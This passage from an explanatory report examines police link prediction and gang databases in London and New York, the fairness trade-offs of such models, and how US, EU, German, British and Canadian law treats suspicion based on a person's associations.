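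This argument comes from research on place-based prediction. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why a model that learns from what patrols discover can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, regardless of the true crime rates. Including crimes reported by residents weakens this feedback loop but doesn't remove it.

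Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that gives a discovery less weight where police were more likely to look. In a simple version, the analyst divides the number of offenders found in each area by that area's share of checks. In round 1 this gives 8/0.8 = 10 for North and 2/0.2 = 10 for South, which is correct.

Neither study examined networks, but the loop should also occur wherever police add their findings to the network, as they do in an intelligence file. It could even be stronger there, because a check on a person often puts that person's contacts on file, even if the person has done nothing wrong, whereas patrolling a street does not give it new neighbours. If each check recorded ten contacts, three rounds would add 2,400 contacts in North and 600 in South.

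Correcting by weighting is harder for a network because the analyst needs to know how likely police were to look at each person, which depends on whom that person knows. If that probability was zero, weighting cannot correct for it. A system that learns only from crawled posts does not learn from police findings, but a force could still start a feedback loop by choosing which forums to crawl. Nobody seems to have measured such a loop in police monitoring of online communities.

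### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

The best evidence on who comes under suspicion comes from two police lists, one in London and one in New York. Officers chose the names, partly based on people's associations and social media. Neither list came from link prediction, and much of their information came from offline sources.

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots, which ministers blamed on gangs. No later review confirmed that claim, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. Each person on the list got an automated "harm score" based on police information such as past arrests and convictions.

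Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) reported that 78% of the people listed were black, whereas police figures attributed 27% of serious youth violence to black people. Gang violence and youth violence are different things, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Amnesty also objected that police treated ordinary parts of youth culture, such as sharing certain music videos online, as signs of gang membership.

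London's gangs matrix shrank each time it was reviewed. It fell by 31% to 2,676 people in the year after a 2018 review for the city's mayor, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor's intervention of Met gangs matrix*. The changes affected nearly 490 people in the lowest band of risk, some of whom had a harm score of zero. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), the force reached a legal agreement in November 2022 with the civil liberties group Liberty, which had brought proceedings over the matrix. Police later removed nearly two-thirds of the names. They clearly did not need most of those names, though removal does not prove that an entry was originally wrong, since people leave gangs and rules change.

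Los Angeles had a similar problem with an offline list of "chronic offenders". The National Academies' workshop report *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) cites a 2019 audit that found 112 of the 637 people listed had zero points under the police department's own criteria.

The Metropolitan Police stopped using the matrix on 13 February 2024. BBC News' *Met Police scraps controversial gang database* attributes the decision to concern over "disproportionality". The force kept the data for a year so that people could ask what it held on them, then deleted it, as the Home Office minister Sarah Jones confirmed in a parliamentary answer (*Gangs*, 2025). Deletion protects the people on the list, but it also means that nobody can now compare the old entries with what those people went on to do, which would have been the best way to measure the errors.

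The Metropolitan Police replaced its Gangs Violence Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which it says listed 1,413 people in March 2024. The assessment uses published methods to weight offences by the harm they cause, so it should depend less than the Matrix did on whom a person knows. Campaigners quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met Police to scrap and replace ‘racist’ Gangs Violence Matrix* expect it to repeat the Matrix's discrimination. They could be right if the offences on record still depend on where police have looked.

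### New York's Criminal Group Database

The New York Police Department (NYPD) has used its Criminal Group Database since 2013. Until October 2023, officers could add someone in two ways. The first required either an admission of membership, which could be a social media post, or identification by two sources. The second required any two items from a list that included "association with known criminal group members", frequent presence at a known location, and "other".

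*Memorandum Decision and Order* (Cogan, 2025), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the database, describes how loosely these rules could be applied. A post reading "Happy birthday gang" could count as an admission. The plaintiffs say that wearing a blue Yankees cap to a local shop could satisfy the second route, if police considered the shop a gang location and blue a gang colour. The NYPD dropped that route in 2023 but kept the people it had already added that way in the database.

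The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025) reports that the 13,989 people listed in June 2024 were 70.5% Black, 28.2% Hispanic and 0.59% white, in a city where roughly half of residents are Black or Hispanic. Officers enter every name by hand, so no algorithm produced this imbalance.

The inspectors also examined the paperwork for 148 people added after the rules changed, 80 of them under 18. For 97 of the 148, social media posts were the only basis. Police had attached images of the posts, but these were too small to assess, so the inspectors had to rely on officers' descriptions. Another 31 entries rested on two sources. In 19 of these the explanations appeared to be copied and pasted, one with the wrong person's name, and in four the officer proposing the entry was also one of the two sources.

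The NYPD must review each adult's entry after three years and each minor's after two. It has to remove the person unless there has been a relevant arrest or the person is in custody, on parole or on probation. In September 2025 the department found 3,846 entries that had missed their review. It then reviewed them and removed 3,478 (90%), which means those people had stayed on the list longer than its rules allowed. The 90% is not an error rate for the original entries, because some of those people may once have belonged to a gang.

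By October 2025 the list had 8,563 names, down from 16,141 in December 2022, but its racial make-up had barely changed. The G.A.N.G.S. Coalition (2025), which campaigns to abolish the list, says that 98% of those remaining are Black or Latino. Removing old entries shortens a list but leaves its proportions unchanged if police remove people of every background at similar rates.

The database could also create a feedback loop, in which a gang label leads to a search and the search leads to an arrest that keeps the label in place. Officers see the label when they look someone up during a stop. One plaintiff alleges that police stopped a car he was in in 2017, ran his name, found him in the database and searched his pockets but not the driver's. He says they found a pocketknife and arrested him for possessing a weapon, a charge that was later dropped. Under the current rules, a weapons arrest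 is a reason to keep someone on the list unless the record is sealed. Cogan doubted that the stop itself had anything to do with the database.

The NYPD denies that the database is biased. Its policy, *Criminal Group Database* (4 February 2026), describes an entry as only an investigative lead, which cannot by itself justify a stop or an arrest. The NYPD concludes from this and other safeguards that the database has no disparate impact. But that argument concerns what happens to people after police list them, and does not explain why nearly everyone listed is Black or Hispanic.

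The database's future was still undecided in early December 2026:

- In the lawsuit, Cogan let the case against the city go ahead on 29 December 2025. He refused for the time being to let three Black men sue on behalf of everyone listed, because he wanted to see police records first. At this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so the ruling does not establish discrimination. The plaintiffs, who had used pseudonyms, now give their real names in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*.
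- The police accepted all 13 of the inspectors' new recommendations in a letter of 15 January 2026 from the NYPD (2026). Officers can no longer count themselves as one of the two sources, and the department must publish yearly figures on entries and removals.
- The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 460* (2026) would abolish the database and forbid a successor. It had 26 sponsors on the 51-member council but had not left committee.
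- Mayor Zohran Mamdani, a critic of the database, pointed to the police reforms when reporters asked about it in April. New York Amsterdam News' *Calls grow for Mamdani to abolish the NYPD gang database* (2026) reports that campaigners fear he is softening.

### What would a fair link predictor do?

Researchers who study fairness in link prediction usually divide pairs into those within a group, such as two people of the same ethnicity, and those between groups. They then ask a model to meet one of two conditions. Demographic parity requires it to flag the same share of pairs in both categories:

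P(flag | same group) = P(flag | different groups)

Equalised odds requires the same recall and the same false positive rate for both kinds of pair. It usually conflicts with the other condition. Suppose people deal more often with members of their own group, and a model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% for every kind of pair.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
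| Real links | 200 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 98 | about 100 |
| Share of pairs flagged | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Precision | 62% | 29% |

The model satisfies equalised odds and fails demographic parity. The reason is that the share of pairs flagged depends on the base rate r:

share flagged = r × recall + (1 − r) × false positive rate

If the error rates are equal, the shares of the two groups that are flagged differ by (r₁ − r₂) × (recall − false positive rate), which here is 0.015 × 0.79, or about 1.2 percentage points. The difference is zero only if the two base rates are equal or if recall equals the false positive rate, in which case the model does no better than chance. Precision differs too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect score for predicting reoffending cannot have equal precision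 and equal error rates for both groups.

Forcing the shares to match would either add wrong flags or lose real links, and the table can be used to work out the minimum of each. Raising the flags on pairs from different groups from 140 to 258 would take 118 new flags. Only 10 real links are left to find there, so at least 108 of the new flags would be wrong. Cutting the flags on same-group pairs from 258 to 140 instead would lose 20 real links even if the model dropped all 98 wrong flags first.

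Demographic parity for pairs can also hide unequal suspicion between groups. Suppose a model flags 8% of pairs within group A, 2% of pairs within group B, and 5% of mixed pairs. If the A pairs and B pairs are equally numerous, the model flags 5% of same-group pairs overall, the same rate as for mixed pairs, so it satisfies demographic parity. Yet two people from group A are four times as likely to be flagged as two from group B. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025), a second paper by Mattos and colleagues, argues that the usual test can hide such differences between subgroups. The paper also considers demographic parity unsuitable for ranked lists, because the measure ignores where each group's pairs appear in the list.

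### Repairs and what they cost

Developers can try to reduce unequal errors by changing the data, the training or the output. Fairwalk (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) changes how the embedding method node2vec takes its random walks. An ordinary walk from someone with eight contacts in group A and two in group B goes to group A 80% of the time. Fairwalk first picks a group at random and then a contact within it, so the walk goes to each group half the time. FairDrop (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) randomly deletes links during training and deletes more of those within a group, so the model learns less homophily, the tendency of people to link to others in their own group. Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues report a small or negligible loss of accuracy.

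Mattos and colleagues (2025) work mainly on the model's output. They use separate predictors for different kinds of pair, then adjust the final ranking, and they report a better balance between fairness and accuracy than earlier methods. Adjusting the output is practical for police because a force could do it to a supplier's scores without access to the model.

None of these methods was tested on police data. The usual test networks include Facebook friendships and citations between scientific papers, where a paper's subject stands in for ethnicity. A small loss of accuracy on such networks is also little reassurance to an investigator, because accuracy is a poor measure of how good the top-ranked leads are.

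Most of these correction methods were developed for recommending friends or content, where a predicted link benefits people and the aim is to increase contact between groups. Because a predicted link burdens people in police work, a correction that adds links between groups would bring more of them under suspicion through acquaintances in other groups, without necessarily sparing anyone in the group that police already watch too closely.

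The other problem is that all of these corrections require knowing who belongs to which group. On an anonymous forum, police don't know members' ethnicity or religion. They could guess from language, usernames or posting times, but then the fairness check would itself become a form of profiling. For forums, it is more practical to compare error rates across visible features, such as the script people write in and how often they post.

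### Biased records or real differences?

Human analysts are biased too, as defenders of these tools can point out, and the New York database supports them. Officers picked the names by hand under rules that allowed a good deal of discretion, and only 82 of the 13,989 people listed were white. It would be hard for an algorithm to do worse. But a force that wants a model for finding gang members would probably train it on a list like this one, and the model would learn the officers' habits along with whatever they got right.

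A better argument for models is that outsiders can test them repeatedly, which they can't do with a detective. An auditor can change one username from a typically English name to a typically Arabic one, leave everything else the same, and see whether the account moves to a different group. Hassane Amadou and colleagues have published the code for HADES, so anyone with suitable data could run this test on it. With a commercial product, only the supplier and perhaps the customer can run it. Scott, a privacy campaigner at the National Academies workshop, wants proof that a tool does not discriminate before police use it, which would put the burden on the supplier.

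The hardest objection to answer is that unequal flags may reflect unequal offending, so they do not prove bias. The NYPD says gangs and crews account for a substantial part of the city's gun violence, according to Smart Cities Dive. In the department's annual reports, Black and Hispanic people have for years made up more than 90% of identified shooting suspects. Police learn of shootings through victims and witnesses, so these figures depend less on where police look than drug arrest figures do.

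The size of the gap still needs explaining. If half the city's residents make up 98.7% of the list, they are about 75 times as likely to be on it as the other half. If the same half made up 95% of shooting suspects, they would be 19 times as likely to be suspects. Near 100%, a small change in the percentage changes these ratios a lot, and gang membership is not the same as shooting someone, so this comparison can't settle whether shootings explain the gap. But the G.A.N.G.S. Coalition says the NYPD has admitted that most people on the list have no connection with gun violence. If so, shooting figures cannot justify the list's make-up.

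The plaintiffs offer another explanation, that police decide what counts as a gang. They say the database leaves out the Proud Boys, other white extremist groups, and Russian and Albanian organised crime. Cogan notes that the NYPD acknowledges not entering every person who fits its criteria. Investigators could test the plaintiffs' explanation by having reviewers apply the entry rules to people of all backgrounds with documented ties to criminal groups, with their names, photographs and addresses hidden. If most of the white people who qualify are missing from the database and most of the Black people who qualify are in it, unequal offending cannot explain the difference.

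For an online system, police could check some accounts chosen at random from each group, so that the measured rate of offending no longer depends on earlier flags. Reliably distinguishing a 5% rate of offending from a 10% rate requires about 430 checks in each group. Reviewers should look only at public posts, since nearly all of these people will be innocent. Comparing precision, the share of flags that prove correct, in each group takes less work but is not enough. Precision was the same in North and South, even though police checked four times as many innocent people in North.

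Police could also compare the flags with evidence that did not come from their own choices, such as victims' reports or the private messages in a leaked database. On Nulled.io, researchers could check whether members who write poor English are flagged more often than fluent members with similar private trades. New York could run a simpler check with its existing records by publishing the race of the 3,478 people it removed from its list and the 368 it kept. If removals were much more common for one group, police had probably been keeping that group on the list with less reason.

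## What do the law and civil liberties say about suspicion by association?

Even if a model made equal errors for every community, there would still be the question of whether police should hold people's contacts against them. Civil-liberties lawyers object to the practice for several reasons that better accuracy would not address, and there is a serious reply to each.

### Guilt by association

A long-standing objection to suspicion by association is that people should answer only for their own actions. US courts have often agreed. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched the customers, and found heroin on one of them. The Supreme Court ruled that search unlawful because being near a suspect does not by itself give police probable cause. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which arose from a civil rights boycott, the Court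 held that people are not liable merely for belonging to a group whose other members commit violence, unless the group had unlawful aims and they intended to further those aims.

The strongest argument for using association is that it is often good evidence. Fraud and drug dealing need at least two people, and a detective who ignored a suspect's contacts would rarely solve a conspiracy. *Ybarra* limits whom police may search but does not stop them from looking up a name. Investigators found hundreds of offenders by tracing payments to Welcome to Video.

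How strongly an association supports suspicion depends on the link, since a shared thread is much weaker evidence than a payment to a suspect site. Membership in a group that an algorithm has put together is weaker still, because the members never joined the group and can't leave it if they don't know it exists.

Labels can also spread from a few people to an organisation that deals with them. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, July 2026) reported that local police had accused a legal assistance group, which Senator Joseph McCarthy had targeted in the 1950s, of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Lawyers who help arrested protesters will have links to nearly all of them, so a network measure such as betweenness would probably rank the lawyers near the top.

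### Chilling lawful speech and membership

People who expect police to record their contacts may stop joining groups, posting or following. In the leading American case, *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let Alabama obtain the names of the civil rights organisation's members in the state. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats, and the Court reasoned that disclosure would drive people away from the organisation even though the state had not banned anyone from joining.

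An analyst could use link prediction to produce a similar list without asking anyone for it. Starting from 50 known members of an organisation, the analyst could score other accounts by how many of the 50 each one follows. The list would contain mistakes, but a person wrongly named on it could suffer the same harm as a real member.

Defenders can reply that the NAACP kept its list private, whereas follows and replies are usually public, and that reading them punishes nobody. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity could not proceed, because the plaintiffs objected only to its existence and could not show a specific harm to themselves. Defenders can also argue that police would be failing in their job if they ignored public threats.

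Chilling effects are also hard to measure, because nobody records the posts that people decide not to write. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. This shows that some people avoid lawful reading when they think someone is watching, but not how many avoid a forum because police might map it.

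The reply is weaker when a government chooses whom to watch based on their opinions. According to EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, a federal judge ruled on 1 October 2026 that three labour unions could go ahead with a lawsuit against the State Department and DHS over viewpoint-based surveillance of online speech. The ruling does not decide whether the unions are right.

The FBI's history also gives critics reason to worry. *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a briefing by the civil-liberties group Defending Rights & Dissent, recounts how the bureau spied on Martin Luther King and the movement against the Vietnam War. In the 1980s, the bureau investigated opponents of US military aid to El Salvador as international terrorists. The group sees the same risk in NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum of September 2025 that sets out a strategy against domestic terrorism and political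 violence, because it argues that the memorandum treats left-wing opinions as a step towards terrorism. The government says it is pursuing violence, and some political violence is real, so the dispute is mostly about which opinions count as a warning sign.

### The Philadelphia bulletin on data centres

A Philadelphia police bulletin shows how police can treat opposition to AI as a warning sign. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published it on 1 June 2026 in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. It came from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre (an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence) inside the city's police department. The bulletin appears to date from 4 December 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could…* (2026), which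 could not verify it independently.

The bulletin's section on data centres, about three of its 13 pages, concludes with "medium confidence" that violent extremists are probably interested in attacking AI data centres in the region. The bulletin acknowledges a lack of specific information about any plan. It lists "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, although the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and protest.

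In some of the posts, users discussed burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives. Others look harmless, such as a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The police department declined to discuss the bulletin, but a spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the centre's analysts use publicly available information and do not treat protected speech as criminal.

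Disruptive protest is a poor indicator for the same reason that short trips to the border are. Even if nearly every attacker took part in it, attackers would be a tiny share of the protesters.

The bulletin is evidence that police monitored posts. Its stated sources are news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from DHS, and the published accounts don't mention network analysis. The users it quotes are unidentified. The natural next step would be to find out who they are and whom they talk to, which would also bring people who commented on the same local blog under suspicion. Sledge and Biddle recall an earlier case in Pennsylvania, whose governor apologised in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking.

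### The posts were public

The privacy objection is that combining many harmless facts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Five years of forum replies, with times and contacts, can show where someone lives, when they sleep, whom they trust and perhaps their faith or illness.

Police answer that the posts were public, so an officer should be able to read them like anyone else. It would be odd if a journalist, a rival gang and an advertiser could all look at a forum but the police could not. Users of a site that advertises stolen cards also have little right to expect police to stay away.

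That argument is convincing for reading posts, but less so for compiling them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations, even though the person made most of those journeys in public and a phone company already had the records. The Court called its ruling narrow and did not address social media, but it accepted that a long, complete and cheaply obtained record of someone's movements differs from what passers-by see.

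Link prediction raises a harder problem for the reply, because the information it infers was never public. Sun's classifier for Nulled.io, for example, predicted who had exchanged private messages. American police normally need a court order to get a record of who messaged whom from a provider. A sufficiently accurate model would give them much of the same information without an order. The defenders' best answer is that detectives have always inferred private dealings from public behaviour, and that a prediction does not reveal what the messages contain. This is fair as long as police treat the prediction as a guess.

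The reply also doesn't cover data that nobody published, such as leaked private messages or posts on invitation-only forums.

### The presumption of innocence

People are presumed innocent until proven guilty in court, and critics argue that risk scores reverse this by making people explain why they resemble offenders. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some crime prediction on the related principle that the authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour, not on behaviour that an AI system predicts.

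The presumption of innocence is mainly a rule about trials. Police can only investigate people who are still legally innocent, so the objection, taken literally, would forbid ordinary investigations. A detective who has a list of six possible burglars does not violate anyone's rights by checking where each of them was at the time.

But suspicion can do harm without any trial. The presumption of innocence did not keep Jelani Henry out of jail. Much depends on what police do after a model flags someone. If officers only read more about that person, the presumption hardly applies. If a flag lets police stop or search someone on less other evidence, they will stop or search innocent people because of the model's mistakes.

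### Secrecy

A person cannot challenge a flag without knowing it exists. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026), a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, uses "synthetic suspicion" to mean police action that rests on a computer's output. Most of the examples involve offline data, including the Border Patrol's stops of drivers and a DHS unit that flagged people by their financial activity. Drivers learned the true reason for a stop only by asking or through court proceedings. Lawyers call this practice parallel construction, in which police find a second, ordinary reason for an action and leave the first out of the record.

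A training slide on facial recognition for Chicago police officers read, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." The advice makes sense only if the software's errors could help a defendant.

Even the officers may not know why a system chose someone. In an Oregon case, an immigration officer testified that a raid had followed a lead from ELITE, a tool Palantir built for ICE that gives each address a confidence score. He said he did not know what data the lead was based on. A judge who questioned him could not learn how often such leads were wrong.

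Police argue that publishing their methods would help offenders evade them. This is true of some details, such as which forums officers have infiltrated. Police also argue that the origin of a lead stops mattering once officers have collected proper evidence. An anonymous tip can lead to a fair conviction without the court knowing much about the caller.

The comparison with a caller is useful because defence lawyers can ask how reliable an informant has been. For a model, they would ask about its precision and threshold. A court could hear these figures without learning which forums police watch, so keeping the error rate secret is harder to justify than withholding the code. A judge could see the rest in private.

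### How an American court might use a flag

To stop someone in the street or in a car, American police need reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. This is a lower standard than the probable cause they need for an arrest or a full search, and courts judge it by looking at all the circumstances together. At the National Academies workshop, the law professor Elizabeth Joh said that the Supreme Court has resisted putting a number on the standard, and that its flexibility allows many kinds of information to count. She expects courts to treat a model's output as one more circumstance, alongside tips and an officer's observations, so the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, is unlikely to limit the use of these models much.

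A judge who weighs a flag together with the other circumstances may count the same fact twice. On the invented forum of 10,000 members, a flag multiplied the odds of guilt by 18 and was right about 15% of the time. If the model flags people largely because they are in contact with a known dealer, an officer might tell the judge both that the software flagged a man and that he is in contact with a known dealer. A judge who treats these as independent facts of equal weight would multiply the odds by 18 twice, giving odds of 324 to 99, or a probability of about 77%. The true probability is still about 15%, because both statements rest on the same fact.

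Joh also described a "handoff problem", in which a system passes its conclusion to an officer but nobody has settled what the officer should do with it. Her example was an officer who keeps returning to an area because of past predictions, although no current one points there. The same could happen to a person if an officer remembers that a model once flagged them. Joh wants rules made for these systems instead of reliance on traditional constitutional tests.

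One older federal rule comes closer to the problem. Title 28, Part 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers criminal intelligence systems that several agencies share and that receive certain federal money. It has three provisions that matter for network models:

- A system may keep intelligence about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime and the information is relevant to that crime.
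- It may not keep information about political, religious or social views, associations or activities unless these directly relate to crime and the subject is under reasonable suspicion.
- Agencies must review what they keep, and may not hold it for more than five years without confirming that it still meets the rules.

On a plain reading, the rule would keep most flags out of a shared file. Belonging to a HADES group such as "Exploit Kit Developers" does not establish reasonable suspicion about each of its 495 members, and neither does a guessed link to a suspect. But a 1998 clarification from the Justice Department allows a suspect's file to include the names of people who are not suspects, as identifying information, if the file clearly marks them as such. A suspect's contacts can therefore enter the system lawfully. The rule doesn't settle whether the mark survives in practice when someone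 exports the file into a network model.

The rule also has wide gaps. It does not cover a police department's own files if no other agency shares them, or an officer who searches a commercial service without saving the results. It probably did not cover the Philadelphia bulletin either, because the bulletin described a trend and named nobody.

### The European ban on predicting crime from profiles

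Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act is the most direct attempt by any of these legal systems to restrict crime prediction about individuals. It bans an AI system if three conditions hold together:

1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
3. It does so solely by profiling the person or by assessing personality traits and characteristics.

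Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour, interests or reliability. The EU AI Act's ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. It also excludes systems used only for national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, but a tool used for both national security and ordinary policing must comply.

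The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, contain the most detailed reading of the ban. They are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They do not discuss link prediction or community detection, so applying them to the three kinds of flag requires interpretation.

A flagged link is a guess that two accounts are in contact. It does not predict that either person will commit an offence, so the second condition is not met and the ban does not apply. This changes if police use the link in a score for one of the two people. Under the guidelines, a map of burglary risk is outside the ban, but a system that uses the map to score a resident counts as scoring a person. The same reasoning should apply to links.

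It is harder to say whether the ban covers **a flagged group**. The guidelines discuss group profiling, such as building a profile of gangsters from past cases. Applying such a profile to a specific individual is profiling and may fall under the ban. A system that sorts posts by subject does not predict anyone's offences, but it does if police treat all 495 accounts in "Exploit Kit Developers" as likely offenders because the system put them there. The result could differ between members, because police had a verifiable fact about the man who posted working code for taking over other people's computers, but much less about the novice who asked a question.

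**Scoring individual people** is the use most likely to fall under the ban. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a police tool that scores children and teenagers partly by their relationships, so that a child can count as high-risk merely for having a high-risk sibling or friend. The Commission considers such a tool likely to be illegal. A system that ranked forum members as future drug sellers based only on their position in the network would be very similar. Its supplier could argue that posting on a drug market's forum is actual behaviour, but the guidelines require any extra element to be real, substantial and meaningful, and a count of posts would probably not be enough.

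The guidelines also give an example of a permitted use. Police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they verifiably took part in dark web chats about buying guns, and a system then combines data on places and number plates to help the investigators. This is allowed because the police had factual grounds for suspicion before they used the system. The word "already" in the exception means that a force cannot use a score to create suspicion and then rely on that suspicion to justify the score.

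| Flag | Banned under Article 5(1)(d)? | High-risk if it is not banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Link between two accounts | No, unless it feeds into a person's score | Probably, if it amounts to profiling |
| Group of accounts | Not for sorting subjects; possibly when police treat members as likely offenders | Yes, if it profiles members |
| Person scored from contacts alone | Probably | – |
| Person scored when verifiable facts already exist | No | Yes |

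Two uncertainties could change how a tool is classified. The first is whether the ban covers tools that look for the person who committed a past crime. The guidelines describe the ban as forward-looking, which would leave such tools out. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a tool for identifying suspects when a child goes missing falls outside the ban because it uses past offences and other verifiable facts. That explanation would be unnecessary if looking for the culprit of an existing crime were always outside the ban. The second uncertainty is what counts as AI. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it may not apply to a simple count of shared contacts, even though it would apply to a neural network that performs no better.

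### What applies in December 2026

The ban on crime prediction has applied since 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no regulator had announced any action under Article 5. An amendment published in July 2026 left the ban unchanged. It also added new bans, in force since 2 December, that concern sexual images and child abuse material.

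A system that the ban doesn't cover can still be "high-risk", which means it is legal but must meet requirements for things such as accuracy and human oversight. The 2026 amendment delayed these requirements for police systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line (Council of the EU, 2026). For now, the Act either bans a police system or imposes none of its high-risk duties, although data protection law and national police law still apply.

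The Commission's draft high-risk guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, describe a system that monitors posts, classifies users by sentiment, posting patterns and networks, and flags possible extremist affiliation. The draft treats this as high-risk profiling and explains why it is not banned social scoring, but does not mention the ban on crime prediction. That may be because affiliation is not always an offence. A flag for belonging to a banned terrorist organisation would be harder to separate from a prediction of crime.

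The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed police "crime analytics" as high-risk, including searches of large data sets for hidden relationships. The Council of the EU (2021) deleted the entry from its draft that year, and it is not in the final Act. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* warned that the change could lead to false correlations and needless arrests. A link predictor now has to meet the high-risk duties only if it counts as profiling. The draft guidelines leave out software that links incidents by time, place and method, but a model that links people is much closer to evaluating their behaviour.

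Human review is the safeguard that European law relies on most. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice required staff to check each match from the automated screening of air passengers individually, using objective criteria. According to the judgment, at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches, so precision was at most about 17%. Reviewers could catch those errors because they had other information to check the matches against. An officer reviewing a link that a model has guessed may have only the posts the model used.

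### Germany: people drawn in through their contacts

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link their databases and analyse them automatically to prevent crimes. Hesse was using software from Palantir. The ruling was about offline police records, but its reasoning does not depend on where the data come from.

The court held that automated analysis interferes with a person's rights separately from the original collection of the data, because it can create new knowledge about that person. It observed that police could produce profiles of people, groups and whole circles with a single click. Police records also include people who have done nothing wrong, such as a witness to a fight or the owner of a stolen bicycle. The court said the analysis could put officers on the wrong track and lead to further police measures against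 such people, which makes false positives a constitutional issue.

The court limited the software's use rather than banning it, and made the permitted purpose depend on how intrusive the analysis is. If the law allows broad data and complex methods, police may use them only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there is a sufficiently specific danger. A legislature that wants a lower threshold has to restrict the data and the methods. The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

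Hesse passed a new law and kept the software. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which organised the original complaints, has since returned to court, including with a July 2025 complaint against Bavaria's law. It objects that Bavaria's system also searches the data of victims and witnesses. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir before it had a legal basis for using the software, which its parliament passed in November 2025. The argument is now mostly about how much the states must narrow the data, and suspects' contacts are among the hardest cases. Leaving them out would protect innocent people but remove much of what makes network analysis useful.

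### Britain and Canada

Britain has no ban on crime prediction. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows police to process data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs only when this is strictly necessary. Under the official code on covert surveillance, repeatedly viewing someone's social media in secret may need formal authorisation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the limits on decisions made entirely by computer. That year the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to ban predictive policing, but the House of Commons did not adopt it.

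The most relevant judgment on association is *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019). John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties, had attended protests against an arms company at which some other people were violent. Police kept records of his attendance in a database on domestic extremism, although he had no convictions. Britain's Supreme Court found this lawful in 2015, but the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping the records had violated his right to private life. The court found a violation even though the protests were public. Police who archive a forum for years could face the same problem over members who broke no law, even if the posts were public.

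Canada has no statute on predictive policing. A federal AI bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses, so police normally need a judge's permission to get one. An IP address often connects a flagged forum account to a person. In 2024, the privacy commissioner found that the RCMP, the national police, had not done enough to check that Babel X, a monitoring tool that ICE also uses, obtained its data lawfully.

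Published criticism in Canada mostly concerns predictions about places. *Illusion of AI neutrality* (Butt, 2026), an opinion piece by a master's student, draws largely on PredPol's record in Los Angeles. It argues that Canada needs formal, public government audits because police are using predictive tools without anyone having assessed their effect on racial discrimination.
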